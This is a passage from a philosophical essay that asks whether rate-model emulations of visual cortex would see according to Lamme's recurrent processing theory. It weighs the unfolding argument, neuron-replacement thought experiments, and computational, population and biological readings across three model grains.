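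It may not even be clear that such a term represents a loop. Suppose one group of cells excites itself with a gain of 0.5, has a time constant of 10 milliseconds and gets a drive of 20. A second group has no connections among its cells, but has a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a drive of 40. With one-millisecond steps, the program for either group is

new x = 0.95x + 2.

The equations are also the same once we multiply out the constants. Only the modeller's notes show that one group has horizontal connections and the other does not. A sigmoid removes this exact ambiguity because it lets a self-exciting patch stay active after its input ends, which slow decay alone cannot do. The model would still represent the patch as a single number that depends on its own past.

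Making the model finer-grained solves this problem, but adding spikes doesn't, because only a finer grain gives separate variables to cells that excite each other. Loops between areas are less vulnerable, since even a coarse model usually has different variables for V1 and V4.

### Unrolled copies

A programmer can also remove the loops from a recurrent network by giving each time step its own copy of the units, so that signals only pass forward from one step to the next. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte call this unrolling in space. The resulting feedforward network gives the same outputs as the original for as many steps as it has copies. To cover 200 milliseconds in one-millisecond steps, a model with a million units would need 200 million, and many unrolled networks would be too large for any brain or device. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, argue that the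 mere possibility of unrolling is enough to disqualify recurrent processing theory as science. For any recurrent network that produces reports of seeing a figure, some feedforward network produces the same reports, and the theory implies that only the recurrent network is conscious. If the feedforward network can be conscious, the theory is false, and if it cannot, no experiment on the two networks' behavior could show that.

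Critics object that the copies behave differently from the original when someone disturbs their parts. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, illustrate this with a machine that has two registers, x and y, each holding 0 or 1. At every step, x takes the old value of y, and y takes the old value of x, flipped if the input is 1. The output is x. If both registers start at 0 and the input is always 1, the output runs 0, 0, 1, 1 and repeats. If y is held at 0, the output stays at 0. The unrolled copy produces the same undisturbed sequence, but it has a different y for every step, and holding the first one after the start at 0 only delays the pattern by one step. To keep the output at 0, an experimenter would have to hold every y at 0. A lookup table that lists the right output for every input history has no y to hold.

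Doerig and colleagues respond that stimulation of the brain is one more input, so another feedforward network could also reproduce its effects on the output. They also refuse to treat internal activity as a sign of consciousness, since a theory is supposed to establish that link. Lamme rejects this restriction when he lets neural signs outweigh reports. In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, a reply to critics, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) argue that theories like his cut consciousness off from anything we can measure, so that we could no longer trust people's reports of their own experience. This seems too strong for Lamme's theory as applied to people, in whom loops and reports usually occur together, but it has some force for machines.

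The clamping test also gives awkward results for the programs that run a rate model.

| Way of running the loop | Where H is | How to hold H at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Two capacitors | One capacitor | Fix its voltage |
| Program that overwrites old rates | One place in memory | Write zero there at every step |
| Program that saves all past rates | A new place in memory for each step | Write zero in each new place |
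| Program that stores p and q | No single place | Adjust both p and q at every step |
| Unrolled network | A separate unit for each step | Silence all of those units |

Modellers often save past rates so that they can plot them later. It is hard to believe that keeping the old rates instead of overwriting them would stop an emulation from seeing. A defender could say that the lasting part is "the current H", wherever the program stores it. Kanai and Ma's view gives this some support, because they allow that a system's real units may be combinations of hardware elements. But H is also a combination of p and q, so the same allowance might let the program with no loop between its variables qualify. Kanai and Ma leave open how to pick out the right units and whether a persistent component like y matters for consciousness.

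### Hurricanes and calculators

The philosopher John Searle objected that simulating a brain no more produces a mind than simulating a storm makes a computer wet. Chandaria and colleagues reply that whether a simulation reproduces the real thing depends on what is simulated. A simulated hurricane is not a hurricane because it contains no moving air or water, but a simulated pocket calculator really does add 2 and 2, because adding is all there is to reproduce. They conclude that Searle's argument assumes consciousness is like the hurricane.

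Kanai and Ma use a different criterion. A machine counts as a simulation if an observer can interpret its states as standing for neurons. It has the brain's organisation only if its own states affect one another in the corresponding ways, including when something disturbs them. They don't claim that any existing computer meets this condition for a brain, or that meeting it would be enough if consciousness depends on biology. They argue that critics have to say what a simulation lacks, not just call it a simulation.

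Recurrent processing resembles the calculator in that using stored numbers doesn't make the result less real. The network of Jehee and colleagues really does separate a figure from its background when it fills in a square and stops at the edges. If loops matter because of what they compute about a scene, a program that computes the same thing through the same exchanges is an instance of recurrent processing.

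Chandaria and colleagues also describe a physical reading, on which loops matter because neurons in higher and lower areas constrain each other's states in real time. On this reading, digital rate models and digital spiking models both resemble the hurricane, whereas the two capacitors do constrain each other in the required way. Whether a rate model satisfies the theory would therefore depend on the hardware it runs on. Moving a fine-grained emulation from a digital computer to analogue hardware might give it visual experience, even if its equations and its responses to every image stayed the same.

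## Whether the theory is neutral about the level of description

Lamme built his theory on recordings from living brains, where loops, spikes, rates and chemistry always occur together, so he has never had to choose between them. Applying the theory to an emulation requires that choice, because the emulation's builders can keep the loops and drop much of the rest.

In the 2022 debate, Dehaene complained that no current theory of consciousness, including his own, is precise enough to yield clear predictions. Mudrik and colleagues list a remedy that is directly relevant to emulations. They say a theory that treats consciousness as a computation should specify the grain at which a system must carry it out, so that we would know to expect consciousness in any system that does. Integrated information theory locates an experience at the grain where a system's parts have the most power to affect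 one another, but Lamme has proposed no comparable rule for recurrent processing theory.

Lamme's writings leave room for three readings. On the computational reading, a system sees if it processes sensory input in loops that produce an organised scene, whatever it is made of. On the population reading, the loops must also run between units that correspond to real groups of cells. On the biological reading, recurrent processing is a state of living neural tissue, much as digestion is a process in the stomach, and a simulation only models it.

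### Loops as computation

In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew on several theories of consciousness to list 14 properties to look for in AI systems, a list reprinted in McClelland's *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024). Two of the properties come from recurrent processing theory. RPT-1 requires a system's input modules, the parts that process sensory information, to use algorithmic recurrence, and RPT-2 requires them to generate organised, integrated perceptual representations. Neither is defined in terms of neurons, so a rate network that groups the pieces of an image into objects over several rounds could have both.

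Chandaria and colleagues also classify the theory as computational functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in processing information. They count the pattern of causes inside the computation as part of that role, so two systems with identical outputs can differ in consciousness if only one computes them through loops. Otherwise, their reading would imply that the unrolled feedforward networks in the unfolding argument are conscious, which Lamme's theory rules out.

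The best argument for the computational reading comes from what the loops achieve. In *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing*, Lamme (2020) sorted visual functions by whether they continue when a person does not see the stimulus. Cells still extract single features and recognise faces. They also register some combinations, such as a certain tilt and direction of motion, because many cells are wired to respond to both.

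Some experiments found illusory contours and colour constancy (our ability to see a surface as the same colour in different light) with stimuli that people could not see, and others did not. But grouping distant parts of an image and separating a figure from its background failed whenever masking hid the image, and continued when people merely failed to attend to it. Lamme concluded that perceptual organisation is the function that marks the step from unconscious to conscious seeing. If so, it seems natural to credit any system that performs this function with conscious seeing.

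The 2020 review also sets a standard for RPT-2. A network that completes the edges of a Kanizsa triangle might only be doing something brains can do unconsciously, so to be safe, an emulation should also separate figures from their background.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* contains a looser and a stricter version of the computational reading. The model, a statistical one from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, uses experts' estimates of whether a system has each of 206 indicators. These indicators raise or lower the probability that the system has each of 20 broader features, which 13 "stances" on consciousness weight differently. In the "pure" recurrent stance, having recurrence is overwhelming evidence that a system is conscious, lacking it is nearly decisive evidence against it, and complexity and hierarchical organisation add little.

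In the "perceptual" stance, integrating information also counts strongly. Similarity to biological systems gives moderate support, but its absence counts only weakly against a system. The sources listed for the pure stance are Lamme's papers from 2000 to 2010, and those for the perceptual stance include his 2020 review. None of the 20 features concerns spikes, so a rate emulation with organised perception should do well under both stances. No score is available for such an emulation, though. The team behind the model expects brain emulations to be better candidates than current AI but doubts that it could find enough experts to rate them.

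Neither the checklist nor the statistical model shows that Lamme's theory is computational. Chandaria and colleagues point out that the checklist approach assumes computational functionalism, so it identifies what the theory requires under that assumption.

People sometimes defend the assumption by arguing that the brain obeys physical laws and a computer can in principle simulate any physical system. Chandaria and colleagues note that the argument also requires the simulation to be feasible and to preserve whatever organisation mental states depend on. Even if the argument worked for a simulation of every ion in the brain, it would do little to support using a rate model, which leaves out most of what the ions do and might therefore leave out part of that organisation.

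### Loops between groups of cells

The population reading also requires that the units in the loop stand for real groups of cells, influence one another through connections that correspond to real ones, and stay selective while they interact.

Biswas and Coen-Cagli's segmentation program groups the parts of a photograph over repeated rounds, so it arguably has RPT-1 and RPT-2. Its variables represent neurons' responses, but they influence one another through steps of a statistical calculation that don't correspond to any nerve fibres. The program could therefore satisfy the computational reading but not the population reading.

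No well-known researcher defends this reading, though Kanai and Ma come close to it when they require a machine's own states to affect one another as the brain's do. Some of the best evidence for it is in Lamme's work. In the table from the 2022 debate, his entry for the theory's key computational feature lists organisation, integration and inference by means of "interactions between units representing individual features". "Units" is a more general word than "neurons", and a unit that represents an individual feature is selective. He also detected recurrent processing in the combined firing of many cells, and he was senior author on the shape-recognition model by Jehee and colleagues, in which each unit stands for a pool of similar neurons.

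This last point is only weak evidence, because a model can explain a signal without having what the signal indicates. Meteorologists' equations explain barometer readings, but the equations have no air pressure. Lamme's group used its networks to explain recordings and did not claim that the networks saw anything.

Case A, which has one excitatory and one inhibitory unit per visual area, fails the requirement of selectivity because almost none of the differences between images reach its units. Suppose signals from the eyes enter the model only through V1, which has one excitatory unit in each hemisphere. The model then receives only an image's average drive to the left and right V1, plus any drive to the two inhibitory units. A face at the top of the left visual field and a face at the bottom produce exactly the same activity in every area if they drive these units equally. The model does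 not fail for lack of possible states, since it would have 10¹⁰⁰ joint states if each of its 100 units could take ten distinguishable rates.

Figure-ground modulation is lost in the same average. If a figure covers 5 percent of V1's map and feedback raises the firing of the cells there from 20 to 40 spikes per second, V1's mean rate rises from 20 to 21. The unit in case A could reproduce that rise, but a slight brightening of the whole image could also produce it, so the loop still runs but carries no information about any figure.

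Case B, with a pair of units for each position and preferred feature, avoids this as long as the cells each unit represents respond alike. This suggests a rule that a unit may stand for any number of cells, provided the theory doesn't depend on differences between them. The rule doesn't settle which differences the theory depends on, but it turns a question about levels of description into one that physiologists can investigate area by area.

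*Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Consciousness and the Intermediate Level Fallacy* objects that researchers working on conscious robots choose a level between physics and experience, such as a global workspace, information or bodily movement, without giving a reason why that level should produce consciousness. One of the levels it lists is "adaptive resonance", the name of Grossberg's theory of matching signals in feedback loops, which he develops with rate models. A sceptic could likewise ask why the activity of groups of neurons should matter. But nobody has explained why activity at the level of spikes or synapses should feel like anything either, so the objection casts doubt on every choice of level and doesn't favour spiking models over rate models.

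### Recurrent processing as a state of living tissue

Block has tied Lamme's theory to biology more closely than Lamme has. In a 2009 comparison of the major theories, he contrasted functional accounts, which machines could satisfy, with a biological account that identifies an experience with a particular kind of brain state. His leading candidate for that state was recurrent activity of the sort Lamme describes. On this view, we found out that the state is recurrent, as chemists found out that water is H₂O. A machine would need the right biology to be in that state.

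In a 2025 paper, Block distinguishes computational roles from the biological mechanisms that carry them out, and argues that the mechanisms may be necessary for consciousness. He adds that a sophisticated machine is a better candidate for consciousness than a simple animal if roles matter most, and that the reverse is true if mechanisms matter most.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth puts the requirement at the level of the whole organism. In Mudrik and colleagues, he calls it an intriguing but still untestable idea that only living systems are conscious, because perception is rooted in the body's effort to keep itself alive. McClelland quotes him saying in 2024 that artificial consciousness might be possible only in machines that are in some relevant sense alive. An emulated visual cortex regulates no body, so on Seth's view it would not meet this requirement however many spikes it had.

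Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru (2025) make an objection that applies more specifically to rate models. They argue that computation in the brain mixes discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry, is shaped by its energy supply, and cannot be separated into scales. A rate model depends on separating scales because it assumes that an average can replace the events beneath it. If they are right, the problem with the rate model is the averaging, and adding more units would help only to the extent that each unit averages over less. However, a spiking network running on a digital computer would also lack the continuous chemistry and the metabolism, so Milinkovic and Aru would reject both models.

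The strongest argument for the biological reading is that all our evidence comes from organisms. McClelland develops this argument for global workspace theory, but it applies directly to recurrent processing theory. Experiments on people and monkeys may show that visual activity is conscious when it is recurrent, but they cannot show whether recurrence is enough by itself or produces experience only in combination with something else that every living brain has. McClelland thinks that to know which, we would need an explanation of why recurrence feels like anything, and Lamme doesn't offer one.

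This shows only that the experiments leave the biological reading open. Someone who adopts it still has to say which biological property matters, and Block, Seth, and Milinkovic and Aru give different answers.

### What Lamme has committed himself to

Lamme gives no explicit verdict on emulations in the writings discussed so far, but several of his remarks bear on them. He attributes the face-detecting camera's inability to see to the processing it lacks. His 2018 search for a "missing ingredient" was meant to set a lower bound on which beings or devices are conscious, which would make little sense if he thought no device could be. He also allows that insects may have the basic mechanisms of experience. Insects have no cortex, so the theory cannot literally require loops between cortical areas, although insects' loops do consist of living neurons.

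His 2006 paper fits the biological reading better, because there he proposed to define consciousness by its neural basis and emphasised synapses and receptors. By 2025 he treated the role of receptors as only a possibility and gave his metaphysical commitment as "functionalism". Functionalism is broader than its computational variety, though Chandaria and colleagues warn that people often confuse the two. For example, a functionalist may hold that a heart is whatever pumps blood, and pumping is not a computation. So the entry rules out the claim that material matters for its own sake, but leaves open whether the function is information processing.

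The rest of the entry is harder to reconcile with his core claims. If the functions only "happen to be" the work of recurrent interactions "in most brains", then something else could presumably perform them in another brain or machine. Mudrik and colleagues also report that, for Lamme's theory, the presence of perceptual organisation is enough to detect a conscious state. The three-layer spiking network of Supèr, Romeo and Keil separates figures from their background without any feedback, so it would count as conscious by that criterion but not by the claim that feedforward activity is unconscious however far it travels.

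Lamme could resolve the conflict by letting the function decide, but then loops would no longer be essential, and a feedforward emulation might see as well as a recurrent one. Or he could keep loops as a requirement and treat organisation as a reliable sign of seeing only in brains, where loops produce it. The second option preserves his theory's distinctive claim and has more support in his texts. In the 2020 review he assigned feature extraction to the feedforward sweep and perceptual organisation to recurrent connections, and treated this division as part of the theory.

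Taken together, his later texts fit both the population reading and a computational reading that requires loops and organisation, and they give little reason to choose between the two. Support for the biological reading has to come from his earlier work or from other people's arguments.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

The best-known argument that biological material does not matter comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, independently of Lamme. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) describes a thought experiment in which a person's neurons are replaced one by one with silicon chips until the brain is entirely silicon. Each chip receives the same signals as the neuron it replaces and sends the same signals at the same times, so the rest of the brain is unaffected and the person's behaviour never changes.

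If the silicon brain had no experience, then the person's experience either vanished with a single chip or faded gradually during the replacement. A sudden disappearance would be strange, because no single neuron seems that important. If it faded, the person at some stage saw pale pink but insisted that it was bright red, while being otherwise rational and attentive. Chalmers found this very hard to believe and concluded that the silicon brain most likely has the same experiences as the original.

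He also imagined a switch that lets a person alternate between a neural circuit and its silicon copy. If the two produced different experiences, the person's visual field would change with every flick of the switch, but they would never notice, because their functional organisation would stay the same.

This argument suits Case C, in which every neuron has its own rate unit. A rate unit placed in a living brain would need an interface, because the neurons around it respond to spikes. The interface could emit spikes at random at the rate the unit computes. If the unit replaced a V1 cell firing at 30 spikes per second, both the original and the replacement would fire in about three of ten presentations during the 10 milliseconds of the feedforward sweep, but not necessarily in the same ones. If the two fire independently, they would both fire or both stay silent in 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or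 58 percent, of the presentations.

The replacement differs from the original in 42 percent of cases, unlike Chalmers's chips, which never differ. But the original neuron also responds differently from one presentation to the next, and each target has thousands of other inputs, so replacing one cell would almost certainly change nothing that the person could notice. As more cells are replaced, any volleys that depend on particular cells firing together would disappear. If the person's behaviour still stayed the same throughout, Chalmers's reasoning would apply, and we could then remove the interfaces between neighbouring rate units. If it changed, the argument would stop there. So whether the argument covers case C depends on spike timing, which physiologists can investigate.

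The argument does not apply to case A. If a pair of units replaces V1 in one hemisphere, a single excitatory rate has to drive every outgoing fibre, and the person would immediately be unable to say where anything was in the opposite half of the scene. Chalmers's conclusion depends on reports staying the same while experience changes, but here the reports change too. We can therefore suppose that experience disappears as well without believing anything strange.

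Case B falls in between. A surgeon could replace one column of about 2,000 cells at a time, in roughly a million steps. Whether each step leaves behaviour unchanged depends on how interchangeable the cells in a column are.

The replaced parts should also be small for another reason. Suppose the surgeon replaced the whole visual cortex at once with a box containing an unrolled feedforward network that sends the rest of the brain the same signals as before. The person's reports would stay the same, but according to Lamme's theory the seeing would stop, at least if it depended on the loops the box removed. Anyone who thinks unchanged reports guarantee unchanged experience must therefore reject the theory. A defender of the theory can accept the replacement argument only for parts small enough that the loops run between them, and case C meets that condition better than any coarser model.

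Lamme's theory also weakens the argument's key premise, because it allows people to be wrong about what they experience. He thinks someone who fails to notice an obvious object in plain view may still have seen it. It then seems less absurd that a person could sincerely report bright red while seeing pale pink. But Lamme explains such mistakes by a lack of attention or memory, and Chalmers's imaginary patient can look at the red patch for as long as he likes, so the argument keeps some of its force.

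### Two cells, a reflex and a laptop

*A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”* states Lamme's hypothesis as a claim about any system. If a system feeds information back from later to earlier stages of processing, it is phenomenally conscious, and otherwise it is unconscious. This version implies that the two-area example of L and H is conscious whenever someone runs its two equations.

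Part of the spinal cord is also recurrent. The motor neurons that drive our muscles excite nearby inhibitory neurons, called Renshaw cells, which inhibit the motor neurons in return. Hardly anyone thinks that this loop sees or feels anything by itself. The objection is therefore an equal problem for the biological reading, because requiring living tissue excludes the two equations but not the Renshaw cells.

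One reply is to accept the conclusion and say that simple loops have very simple experiences. The pure stance in the Digital Consciousness Model allows this, because on that stance consciousness is potentially present wherever there is recurrence. The model's developers warn more generally that there are fairly trivial ways to satisfy any theory of consciousness, and that versions of a theory differ in how much they demand. But if we accept the conclusion, the monkey experiments no longer support the theory. In those experiments, loops accompany seeing and disappear along with it. If every loop were conscious, some experience would remain in an anaesthetised monkey's cortex wherever neurons still excited one another.

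Another reply is to require an organised scene, as RPT-2 does. This excludes both the equations and the Renshaw cells, since neither separates a figure from its background. The reply fits Lamme's texts best. However, the model by Jehee and colleagues does separate figures from their background, through loops, and its V1 has only 8,192 units per layer, so an ordinary laptop can run a network of that size. If organisation through loops is enough, this network sees textured squares, a consequence that Lamme might not welcome.

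We could also shrink the network to 32 units, with a 4 × 4 grid of positions and two tilts at each, and it could still mark a patch of four positions as different from the rest. The theory does not determine the size at which such a network would begin to see. A supporter could say that experience comes in degrees and that the small network has very little of it, but this is a mild form of the first reply.

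Someone might instead require that the loop have the right background. Block distinguishes the core neural basis of an experience, the part that makes it an experience of motion rather than of a face, from the total basis, which also includes everything else the experience requires. Cells in a dish might reproduce the core without producing any experience. Lamme similarly says that the eye contributes to vision, although an isolated eyeball sees nothing. On this reply, loops in visual cortex are conscious only in a system that is awake in the relevant sense, and neither the two equations nor the Renshaw cells are awake in that sense.

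An emulation of visual cortex alone might fail that condition, with or without spikes. Its builders could add a steady input to stand for the arousal signals that a waking cortex receives from deeper parts of the brain, and the Wilson-Cowan equations already have terms for outside input. A constant might be enough if the background only keeps the cells excitable. If the background contributes something that the theory doesn't describe, nobody can say whether a constant would be enough.

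The most cautious reply is that the theory was never about all systems. Lamme notes in his 2020 review that researchers mostly find correlations between brain processes and consciousness, and that it is hard to show that a process is both necessary and sufficient. If the theory claims only a correlation, it concerns the difference between seeing and not seeing in brains that are conscious either way, and would imply nothing about spinal cords or equations. This avoids the objection completely, but the theory would also imply nothing about emulations.

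McClelland thinks the evidence supports only this kind of neutrality about AI in general. His argument is about machines that work on the same principles as current AI, and he sets aside future ones that are much more like organisms. An emulation of visual cortex is hard to place in either group, because it would copy an organism's wiring more closely than any chatbot does but would probably run on the same kind of chip. He mentions the emulation of a fruit fly larva's wiring as a case that raises the question, but he doesn't answer it.

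### Verdicts on three grains

The table applies each reading to the three cases, assuming that the hardware does not break the loop and that the model accurately reproduces the brain's feedback at the model's own level of description.

| Reading | Case A: one pair of units per area | Case B: one pair per position and feature | Case C: one unit per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational, loops alone | Yes, because the areas exchange signals in loops | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, for the same reason |
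| Computational, loops and organisation | No, because one rate per area cannot separate a figure from its background | Yes, if its loops group the scene | Yes, if its loops group the scene |
| Population | No, because each unit lumps together cells that prefer different things | Probably, if the cells behind each unit respond alike | Probably, if rates and not spike times determine how the cells affect one another |
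| Biological | No, because it contains no living neurons | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason |

Case A satisfies recurrent processing theory only if the theory is read as saying that loops alone are enough, and on that reading the two equations for L and H satisfy it too. A supporter of the theory who rejects trivial loops therefore has good reason to reject case A, and the whole-brain models that use the same level of description.

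In the row for the population reading, adding units could remove the worry about case B but not the one about case C. If both worries are justified, neither model would qualify, and a spiking emulation would have an advantage that it has in no other row of the table.

The entry in the biological row would be the same for a spiking emulation. Block could say that the simulated spikes lack the mechanisms of real ones, and Seth could say that they keep nothing alive. We also couldn't test the biological reading by examining the emulation. On that reading, a case C model could fill in every figure at the right moment, lose the effect when its builders cut the feedback, and be an excellent model of seeing without seeing anything.
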